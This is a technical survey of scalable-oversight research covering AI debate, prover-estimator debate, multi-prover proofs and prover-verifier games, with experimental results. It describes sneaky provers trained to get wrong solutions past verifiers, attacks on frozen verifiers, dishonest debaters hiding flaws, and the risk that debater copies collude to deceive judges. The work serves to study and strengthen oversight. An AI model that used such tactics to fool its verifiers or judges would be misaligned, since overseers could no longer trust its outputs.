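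| Debater | Judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |

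In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct ones it rejected stayed about the same. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which pairs improved, since it is nearly the same in the third and fourth rows. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so these results can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. Using a simpler prompt halved the gain for the larger Qwen pair, to 7.3 points.

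Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one. The exchange of arguments is important in the theory, but in these experiments nearly all the benefit came from hearing a second opinion. An evaluator could get most of that benefit by asking for one critique.

Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it ($p=0.028$), while consultancy left accuracy about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The real improvement is probably smaller than it looks. With two options, a group that started at 41.3% would be expected to rise to 50% if everybody answered again at random. The two groups' final accuracies differ by only nine points,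 and with 507 participants spread over five experiments, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant.

### What a debate rating measures

In a tournament of debates, each debater's win rate is the share of its debates in which the judge picks its answer. Debaters swap sides so that neither benefits from having the easier answer. The formula used for The Token Games turns the win rates into Elo ratings. These ratings don't require an answer key, and they measure how persuasive a debater is to a particular judge.

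To see whether truth has anything to do with it, Khan and colleagues gave each debater two ratings: $E^C$ for debates in which it defends the correct answer and $E^I$ for those in which it defends the wrong one. This does require an answer key. If two copies of the same model debate each other, the judge is right whenever the copy on the correct side wins, so the predicted accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}.$$

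Suppose model X is rated 1300 when it argues for the right answer and 1250 when it argues for the wrong one, while model Y is rated 1200 and 1000. X should win 71% of its debates with Y, and 57% of those in which Y argues for the right answer. X is the better debater, but a judge would be right only 57% of the time when watching two copies of X debate, compared with 76% for two copies of Y.

In Khan's tournament of 20 debaters, those with higher ratings had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer, and judges were more accurate when these debaters argued against copies of themselves. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues also found that all their debaters did better on the correct side, but the advantage didn't clearly grow with skill on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Developers train these models to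 be honest, so part of the advantage may come from their being bad at defending falsehoods. A model trained to deceive might have less trouble.

A high win rate also doesn't show that the debater could answer the question itself, because the experimenter told it which answer to defend. In open debate the model chooses, but Kenton and colleagues took its choice from the answer it gave when asked the question directly. They therefore knew how often the model was right before the debate began.

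The ratings can also change with the judge, as Khan and colleagues found when they rated the same debaters using different judges. In Kenton's study, the Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because they preferred models of their own family. Elo also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) calls this assumption Elo's central limitation. It may fail if one debater's style works especially well against another's.

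Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated the judges too. They had 13 models debate and judge questions from four datasets, and compared the resulting ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges with higher general ratings did better, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. The same model argued both sides, so any extra skill helped the true answer and the false one alike, and the debaters' ratings could stay flat even if stronger models were more persuasive. An evaluator can therefore use this set-up to measure the judge, but can learn almost nothing from it about the debater.

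Engels and colleagues use these trends to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system with a general rating 400 points higher, if the overseer could work up to it through models of intermediate strength. The estimate is 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other oversight games. These percentages are not directly comparable, because random play almost never wins the other games, while a judge in debate who picks a side at random succeeds half the time. The debate estimate therefore implies that the judge would be of almost no use. All four estimates also extrapolate beyond the data, since the ratings of the tested models covered a range of only 274 points.

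### A flaw that neither debater can find

When an argument is too long for the judge to read, the debaters can use recursive debate. One debater splits its claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the disputed piece is small enough for the judge to check. This works if the opponent can find the flaw. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can prevent that, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

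Her example was prime numbers. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than 92, so the debater makes four smaller claims: there is no factor from 2 to 25, none from 26 to 50, none from 51 to 75 and none from 76 to 92. The first three are true, but the fourth is false because 8,633 is 89 × 97.

The honest debater can show that 8,633 isn't prime without finding a factor. If it were prime, dividing $2^{8632}$ by 8,633 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 7,020. A computer can do a similar calculation quickly for a number with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number if it is the product of two large random primes. With such a number, both debaters know that one of the smaller claims is false, but not which one. The honest debater can only guess, and if the dishonest one splits its claim into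 ten parts six times in a row, the honest one will guess right every time in about one debate in a million.

This can happen without any plan to deceive. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that such arguments emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to locate the flaw. The prover still splits the claim, but the second player, the estimator, only estimates how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The prover gains if it is right about the direction and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to how far off the estimate is.

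Take a huge number that isn't prime, split into four ranges as before. The estimator says that exactly one of the four claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a probability of 3/4, while the probability that all four are true is zero. The estimator has rejected the whole argument without knowing where it fails. Suppose the prover picks a range, says that 3/4 is too low, and the judge can settle the matter. The prover gains 1/4 if the claim is true and loses 3/4 if it is false. If it can't tell which range contains the factor, its average gain is

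$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14-\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34=0.$$

In the full protocol, the prover keeps splitting the part it picked. Each round compares the estimates for the new parts with the previous estimate for the whole, and human judgement settles the last round. Later rounds are worth more, so an estimator that lies early and corrects itself later loses more than it gained.

If the number is prime and the estimator gives the same four estimates, an honest prover can call any of them too low and gain 1/4. But if the prover splits its claim into 1,000 ranges, the estimator can give each a probability of 0.999 and still call the whole claim false. The honest prover then gains only 0.001, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the number.

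The stability condition excludes such arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. If a claim needs all 1,000 parts to be true, $\rho$ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two thirds do. With 300 studies, 50 of the 200 favourable ones would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4, as it would be with 3,000 studies.

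If the splitting goes $d$ levels deep, an honest prover with a stable argument, whose parts it can all answer, earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. Against a good enough estimator, any prover's average payoff is at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. With $\rho=4$ and $d=2$, the honest prover earns at least 0.0156, and one that is right 60% of the time earns at most 0.0094 plus the margin. The payoff could therefore serve as a test score, but an evaluator would need many debates to see such a small difference.

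A low payoff is ambiguous, because the prover may be able to produce the right answer but not a stable argument for it. A mathematical proof typically depends on every one of its steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical claims with a tool such as Lean and using the estimator for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

A high payoff is also hard to interpret, because a poor estimator lets the prover earn more than it should. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure in the proof can't be used to build one because it requires the true answers. The bound on the estimator's size grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each split, so the prover can make only a few smaller claims at a time. The current version of the theorem dates from July 2026 and corrects an error in the original definition of stability. Brown-Cohen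 and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

### Questioning two provers separately

A second prover can also help without arguing against the first. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson proposed proofs in which the verifier questions two provers who can't communicate, much as police question two suspects in separate rooms. This lets a verifier check far more kinds of claims than it could with one prover.

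Suppose two provers claim that a map of Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours share a colour. The claim is false, because all four countries border one another. The verifier picks one of the six borders at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the two countries on it. It asks the second prover for the colour of only one of those two countries, also picked at random. It accepts if the first prover's two colours differ and the second prover gives the same colour as the first for the country they were both asked about.

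A single prover that heard both questions could make up new colours each time and always pass. The second prover doesn't know which border the verifier picked, so it loses nothing by fixing one colour for each country in advance. With three colours, at least two countries must have the same colour, and the verifier picks the border between them at least one time in six. The first prover then has to name two different colours, at least one of which contradicts the second prover's choice, and the verifier has an even chance of asking the second prover about that country. The verifier therefore has at least a one in twelve chance of catching the lie in each round, and the provers have at most about a one in 6,000 chance of surviving 100 rounds.

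The provers may agree on all their answers beforehand, or even be the same program, as long as neither learns the other's question. Two copies of a language model could therefore serve as the provers if they run in separate sessions and have no shared files or memory to pass messages through. The protocol works because, when the provers' claim is false, no set of colours is both consistent and valid, so even perfectly coordinated answers fail the check on some questions.

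Most questions evaluators want to ask aren't like this. A wrong answer about biology can be consistent with other wrong beliefs, and two copies of a model will probably share those beliefs. They can answer separately, agree on every detail and still be wrong. The verifier then has to treat agreement as evidence, which is useful only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the questions. They agree on 68%, and 94% of the shared answers are right. If both are wrong on 12% instead, they agree on 84% of the questions, and 86% of the shared answers are right. Two models with identical errors always agree, and their shared answers are right 80% of the time, so the second model adds nothing.

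Copies of a model can be close to this last case. When all eight of Sonnet's samples agreed on an answer to a GPQA Diamond question, that answer was still wrong about one time in twelve. If the samples had made independent errors at Sonnet's overall rate, all eight would have been wrong on about one question in 100,000. Models from different developers may share fewer errors, but they have probably learned from much of the same text, including its mistakes.

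Carro and colleagues had groups of model judges deliberate and found some evidence in favor of mixing models. When all the judges in a group were the same model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answers more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs. In mixed groups the reverse was true, but no form of group decision significantly improved the model judges' overall accuracy.

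Debaters can also miss the same errors. If a model doesn't recognise an error, a copy of it arguing the other side will probably not point it out. Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and this may be especially easy for two copies of one model. Before relying on a second prover, an evaluator would be wise to measure how often the two models make the same mistake on questions with known answers.

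## Training the prover and the verifier on the game

Most of the models in the experiments above had not been trained on the game. With training, the prover can learn which arguments the verifier accepts, and the verifier can learn which of those it should reject. Whether this produces reliable proofs depends partly on which player chooses its strategy first.

### Who commits first

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analysed a game in which the prover sends one message and the verifier then answers yes or no. The verifier tries to answer correctly, while the prover tries to get a yes even when the right answer is no.

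A simplified version of one of their tasks shows why the order matters. Somebody tosses a fair coin, and only the prover sees how it lands. The prover sends the verifier either a photograph of the coin, which it can't fake, or a blank sheet. The verifier replies with a probability $q$ that the coin shows heads. The prover's loss is $-\ln q$, so it does better when $q is higher, whichever side came up. The verifier's loss is $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to the side that came up.

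Suppose the prover commits to a strategy first and the verifier adapts to it. If the prover sends a photograph every time the coin shows heads, a blank sheet means tails. The verifier then answers $q=0$ and the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover photographs only half of the heads, a blank sheet means heads one time in three, and the prover's average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If it always sends a blank sheet, the verifier answers $q=\tfrac12$, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. No strategy does better, so the prover never proves anything. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". It depends on the logarithm in the loss, which gives the prover a lower average loss when the verifier always answers 50% than when its answers are a mixture of high and low probabilities.

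Now suppose the verifier commits to its strategy first, and answers heads only when it receives a photograph of heads. The prover no longer gains anything by sending a blank sheet, so its best reply is to send the photograph whenever it can, and the verifier is always right.

Game theorists call a game with this structure a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, chooses its best reply. The leader takes that reply into account when it chooses. With the verifier $v$ as leader and the prover $p$ as follower, a Stackelberg equilibrium satisfies

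$$v^*=\arg\min_v L_V\bigl(v,\,p^*(v)\bigr),\qquad p^*(v)=\arg\min_p L_P(v,p).$$

If both players choose their strategies simultaneously, the relevant concept is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The good protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the prover sends only blank sheets and the verifier always answers 50%.

The point at which the players learn the question also matters. If the verifier knows the question before it chooses its strategy, and the answer is yes, it can choose to always say yes without learning to check anything. Anil and colleagues analyzed all eight possible orders of choosing strategies and learning the question, assuming that an error-free protocol exists.

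| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the question (2 orders) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, then see the question (1 order) | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then they see the question (1 order) | No | No | The prover sends nothing informative |
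| Verifier sees the question before it commits (4 orders) | No | No | The verifier fixes its answer without checking |

When an evaluator publishes a verifier and then tests models against it, the verifier commits first. MERLIN-BENCH works this way, as does any other test with a fixed program verifier.

Working out how a prover would respond to every small change in the verifier takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the two networks by updating them in turn and aimed for a Nash equilibrium instead. They proved that this training reaches the good protocol in the task behind the coin example if the prover initially sends every message some of the time. The verifier then receives a few genuine proofs by chance and learns to rely on them, which rewards the prover for sending more.

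### Attacking a frozen verifier

A verifier can become accurate in training without learning to check proofs. It may instead learn to recognise a pattern that the prover's messages tend to show when the correct answer is no. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier after training and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover further against it, and they used an optimiser to search directly for the messages the verifier was most likely to accept.

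In one task, each image was a grid of 10 × 10 coloured squares containing a plus sign, and the verifier had to determine the colour of the plus. The verifier could see only part of the image, so the prover sent it a location to inspect. After training on the game, the verifier recognised every true claim under both attacks. It scored 1.00 at resisting false claims from the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. When the claimed colour was wrong, the prover had learned to send the location of the most misleading patch, and the verifier inspected that patch and rejected the claim.

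For comparison, they trained another verifier with a prover whose objective was always the correct answer. This verifier scored zero against both attacks. The published tables label the score "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have zero precision. The accompanying text calls it specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which is presumably the right label. If so, the second verifier accepted every false claim. Its prover had never been trained to mislead it, so nothing in its training rewarded checking.

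### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on a version of this game, using grade-school mathematics problems. The models and problems are now dated, so the experiment's design matters more today than its scores.

The prover writes out a solution that ends in a numerical answer, and the verifier, a much smaller model, gives the solution a score. They don't converse. One model plays both the helpful prover, which should convince the verifier of correct solutions, and the sneaky prover, which should convince it of wrong ones. The instructions tell the model which role to play. Training goes in rounds:

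1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning to get high scores from this verifier in both roles, on a separate set of problems.
3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training examples, and both models start again from their original weights.

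A sneaky trick that works in one round thus becomes a training example for the next verifier.

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem $x$, one correct ($z_+$) and one wrong ($z_-$). If $V$ is its score, the loss for a pair is, apart from a small term that keeps the scores near zero,

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V(x,z_+)-V(x,z_-))}}.$$

If the correct solution scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the wrong one does, it is 2.13.

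To reward the prover, Kirchner and colleagues compute a relative score $V'$ for each solution by subtracting the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution fits the prover's role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or if it is wrong and the prover is sneaky.

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it doesn't}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

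Suppose four solutions have relative scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, and only the first is wrong. The helpful prover gets rewards of −3, 1, −1 and −1. The sneaky prover would get 3, −1, −1 and −1 for the same solutions.

This reward departs from the theory, which requires any solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than any that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that meets this requirement, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers quickly adopted different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the errors. A very small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout training with that reward, but did no better than chance in the last round with the main one. The risk that a verifier learns such a shortcut also led Anil and colleagues to freeze their verifier and attack it.

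The published examples show how the sneaky prover changed during training. In an early example, Alex has 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them, and the problem is to find how many are left. The solution includes speculation that his relatives may have pressured him into selling lemonade. In a later example, two flatmates are splitting the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution is tidy, but it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and puts each flatmate's share at $100 instead of $75.

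The verifier in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went much the same way when the verifier had up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and it produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

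### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that people could check, so they used the small verifier as a stand-in for a person. For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several methods for each problem, and were largely unintelligible by the end of training.

Seventy-five people then made almost 16,000 judgements of solutions from the different provers, with 45 seconds for each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The final helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

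The helpful prover was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover improved half as much as the prover trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports final accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the other.

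The finding about people has some limits. The judges saw only problems for which the prover produced both correct and wrong solutions in 128 attempts, which excluded about a third of the problems in each round. The training also counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was correct, so the prover could get a reward for faulty reasoning that reached the right answer.

There is weaker evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch. In a pilot study, ten judges saw the rounds in order over a month, and their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

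### Separating the solver from the translator

The helpful prover has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested dividing this work between two models, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tests the idea. A solver learns only to get the right answer and then stays fixed. A translator turns the solver's text into a proof that the verifier can check. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator has the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

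The experiment used small, old models. The solver and translator used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier used Qwen2 with 1.5 billion. The test set had 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained on the ordinary game | 22.3% |

By this measure, the decoupled game cuts the tax from 34.7 points to 0.1. But the design almost guarantees that result, because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and require it to end with that answer. The translator only has to copy a number to preserve the accuracy, and it did so 99.8% of the time.

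The ordinary game also did unusually badly here, keeping about a quarter of the accuracy gained by training for correctness, whereas Kirchner's prover kept half. The paper suggests another explanation, that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before it began writing its proof.

Whether the translations are easier to check matters more, but the experiment didn't include human judges. One published example is discouraging. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the total is 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's proof gives 42 for yesterday, 126 for today, and 168 as the answer. The sneaky translator's proof has the same first two steps and ends with 126. The faithful proof is shorter than it was before training, but it leaves out the addition, the one step that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

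### From one message to a conversation

The verifiers in these training experiments couldn't ask questions. In the more general game that Hammond and Adam-Day define, players exchange messages through channels and see only the channels they belong to. The rules determine who may write in each channel and when, and the game ends when one verifier announces its verdict. Different rules produce different protocols, and complexity theory indicates which claims each protocol could settle in principle.

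| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Can messages go back and forth? | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, as in Anil and colleagues | 1 | 1 | No | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | 1 | No | MA |
| Debate | 2 | 1 | Yes | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | 1 | Yes | PSPACE |
| The same with two provers questioned separately | 2 | 1 | Yes | NEXP |
| Zero-knowledge version with one prover | 1 | 3 | Yes | PSPACE |
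| Zero-knowledge version with two provers | 2 | 3 | Yes | NEXP |

MA resembles NP, except that the verifier may toss coins and has a small chance of error. In the Merlin-Arthur classifier, the verifier receives one piece of evidence from either a helpful or an unhelpful prover, without knowing which. NEXP contains claims whose certificates may be exponentially long, too long for the verifier to read. The verifier can still check these claims by questioning two provers separately, as with the map of four countries.

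A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except whether the claim is true. The zero-knowledge versions add a second verifier, which tries to learn more than that, and a simulator, which tries to produce the same conversation without talking to the prover. If the simulator succeeds, the second verifier can have learned only what it could have worked out without the prover. Such a proof could let a company demonstrate what its model can do without giving others material for copying it.

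Like Shamir's theorem, these classes assume a prover of unlimited power, so they don't predict how much a language model will learn to prove.

### When a good average hides bad errors

Anil and colleagues' theorem about verifier-first games assumes that some protocol never makes an error, which restricts the theorem to claims in NP. Hammond and Adam-Day argue in their Proposition 7 that it fails without this assumption. They call a proof system valid if its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1, so the verifier is more likely to accept any true claim than any false one. They argue that even if a valid system exists, an equilibrium of the single-message game needn't be valid, and a valid system needn't be an equilibrium.

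The verifier minimises its average loss, but a proof system has to work for every claim. Suppose 98% of claims are common, 1% are rare and true, and 1% are rare and false. The prover's messages contain no useful information, and the verifier can choose between two rules or mix them. Rule A is always right about common claims and always wrong about rare ones. Rule B has an 80% chance of being right about any claim. Rule B is valid on its own, since its error rates on true and false claims add up to 0.4.

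If the verifier uses rule A with probability $w$ and rule B otherwise, it is right about common claims with probability $0.8+0.2w$ and about rare ones with probability $0.8(1-w)$. Its average loss is

$$-0.98\ln(0.8+0.2w)-0.02\ln\bigl(0.8(1-w)\bigr),$$

which is lowest at $w=0.9$. The verifier is then right 96% of the time overall. But it rejects 92% of rare true claims and accepts 92% of rare false ones, so its errors add up to 1.84 and it is far from valid. A prover that could choose which claims to make would only need to choose rare ones.

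The published counterexample is more elaborate. Its first half correctly shows that a valid system needn't be an equilibrium. Its second half appears to contain a mistake, because in what it presents as an invalid equilibrium, the prover could do better by switching to another permitted strategy.

Hammond and Adam-Day replace the averages with worst cases in their own protocol, the neural interactive proof. Let $e_1$ be the verifier's highest probability of error on a true claim, and $e_0$ its highest on a false one. The verifier minimises $e_1+e_0$ and the prover minimises $e_1-e_0$. In the example, the verifier would now use only rule B. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate Stackelberg equilibria of this game with the verifier as leader.

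Nobody can measure $e_1$ and $e_0$ from a sample of claims, because the sample may not include the worst claim. One proposed remedy is to add a player that searches for the claims on which the verifier does worst. The experiments use ordinary training on average performance, so the theorem doesn't apply to the verifiers trained in them.

### Experiments with graphs and faulty code

Their first experiment again uses graph isomorphism, with small neural networks and graphs of about ten points. They limited the verifier's network so that it couldn't distinguish all the graphs by itself. With the conversational protocol, the verifier learned to recognise true claims almost perfectly. The single-message protocol, debate and separate questioning of two provers didn't improve its performance.

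This favours conversation partly because of the task. The verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other, which it can't do if only the prover may write. The verifier can still do this with two provers, but the method is harder to learn. The prover made the largest difference to verifiers that couldn't solve the task alone but were large enough to learn how to question the prover.

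In the second experiment, which is closer to practical use, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program did what a written description required. For each problem, Hammond and Adam-Day took two programs written by people and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned both models for eight rounds on earlier conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

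All the protocols improved accuracy somewhat over a verifier trained alone. The conversational protocols that used one prover or two separately questioned provers improved it most, by around 11%. The researchers also ran every test problem ten times and counted the ones the verifier got wrong every time. The protocol with two separately questioned provers had the fewest of these.

Part of the protocols' advantage comes from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone began by rejecting too many programs, and learning only from its correct verdicts made this worse. When the researchers replaced some verdicts with the true answer during training, the solo verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the protocols changed little. Under every protocol, this also reduced the number of problems that the verifier always got wrong, and it particularly helped debate. The training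 method may therefore matter as much as the protocol.

### What a trained prover's score measures

In the decoupled experiment, the original model solved 9.6% of the problems and the trained solver solved 57.0%. The original model may have been able to solve many of the additional problems but failed to carry its reasoning through to an answer. Training on 8,000 problems may also have taught it new methods. Training can sometimes reveal abilities that a model already had, but the two scores can't distinguish these explanations. The higher score does show that this model could learn to solve most of the problems with that amount of training.

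Training on the game can also make a model look less capable than it could be. By the figures above, an evaluator who trained only Kirchner's helpful prover would have measured an accuracy of about 60%, although the same original model could reach 80% with a different reward. Training a second copy of the original model for correctness alone would show how much of the shortfall comes from having to satisfy the verifier. This requires an answer key, but Kirchner's method already needs one for the verifier's examples and the prover's rewards.

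Changes in the acceptance rate are harder to interpret when the verifier is also learning. Suppose a prover's acceptance rate rises from 50% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. The prover may have improved, or the fifth-round verifier may be more lenient. If the fifth-round verifier also accepts 65% of the first-round prover's solutions, training has made no measurable difference to the prover. An evaluator should therefore save the prover from every round and test them all with the same verifier, on problems that neither player saw in training. This problem doesn't arise if the verifier is fixed code, as in Self-Proving Models.

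### How far a sneaky prover tests the verifier

An evaluator can use a sneaky prover to estimate how easily the verifier can be fooled. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against frozen verifiers from five rounds, using three rewards, and counted the training steps each attack needed to succeed. For two of the rewards, an attack succeeded when at least 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored these as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. For the third, which depended only on the verifier's score, an attack succeeded when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

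Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool, and larger ones were harder to fool. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within the 8,000-step limit against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Two of the three attacks kept working against verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size until round four.

A successful attack gives a lower bound on the soundness error. If three sneaky provers get 5%, 12% and 31% of their wrong solutions accepted, some prover can fool the verifier at least about 31% of the time. The average, 16%, means little because a dishonest prover would use the most successful method.

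A failed attack by one prover does not limit how often another could fool the verifier. If a sneaky prover submits 300 wrong solutions and the verifier rejects them all, that prover's success rate on similar problems is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. But another prover might have found a weakness after more training, with a different reward, or from a different starting model. Kirchner and colleagues concede that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover, even within one family of models. Their definition of soundness covers only provers from the same family as the helpful one.

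The number of steps an attack takes is a useful estimate of how hard a verifier is to fool by that method. A verifier that takes 5,000 steps to fool is harder to fool that way than one that takes 500. An evaluator can't apply this estimate to a newer, more capable model, which may need far fewer steps. Before using the verifier to score such a model, the evaluator should train a new sneaky prover from it and attack the verifier again. This means deliberately training a capable model to mislead, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn that what it learns may work on people too.

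## How the games compare with prompting for best performance

To find the best a model can do, an evaluator has to draw out its ability (elicitation) and confirm that its output is correct (verification). Prompting and training are used for elicitation, while a prover-verifier game is used mainly for verification and may or may not also draw out more ability.

Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 problems, but with a plain prompt it solves only 40 and claims to have solved 70. A perfect verifier accepts the 40 correct solutions and rejects the other 30. This gives the evaluator an accurate count of correct solutions, but one that is still 20 below what the model could solve. A better prompt might raise the number of correct solutions to 55, but without a verifier or an answer key, the evaluator can't tell them from the wrong ones.

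| | Prompting | Training | Game with a program verifier | Game with a model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a success shows | The model can do the task when asked this way, if someone can check the answer | The model can do the task after this training, which may have taught it how | The model and its tools can produce the proof | The model can convince this verifier |
| Main cost | Trying many prompts, with enough repeats to rule out chance | Good demonstrations or a reliable reward, plus computing time | Writing the protocol, the verifier and a generator of instances | Several model calls per question, plus claims that people have marked |
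| Access needed | Sending prompts | Changing the weights | Exchanging messages, usually with tools | Exchanging messages |
| Typical failure | Nobody finds the prompt that works | Training teaches a new ability or misses a hidden one | A capable model gets the protocol wrong | The verifier accepts a persuasive error |

How the games compare in compute and setup work depends heavily on the alternative. Deliberation needs fewer model calls than self-consistency, but it requires a calibrated verifier, whereas self-consistency only requires counting how often repeated answers agree. A program verifier takes a lot of work to write but almost no compute to run.

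### Four prompts for the same proofs

Better prompts helped GPT-5.6 Terra pass more of MERLIN-BENCH's interactive cases. Shu and colleagues compared four prompts on all 40 cases, keeping the verifiers and their error bounds the same.

| Prompt | What it adds to the standard instructions | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 9 |
| Engineer | Advice on carrying out the protocol | 14 |
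| Student | A general method for each family of problems | 9 |
| Expert | The student advice, how the instance was built and a strategy for it | 22 |

The engineer prompt mostly sets deadlines. The model should send its first message within 90 seconds if the rules allow, give up on unpromising searches after 420 seconds and send its last message by 570 seconds. It should also use a single program for all its messages and save each reply before reading it. With this advice, runs with an execution fault fell from 18 to 15 while passes rose by five, so fewer faults explain only part of the gain.

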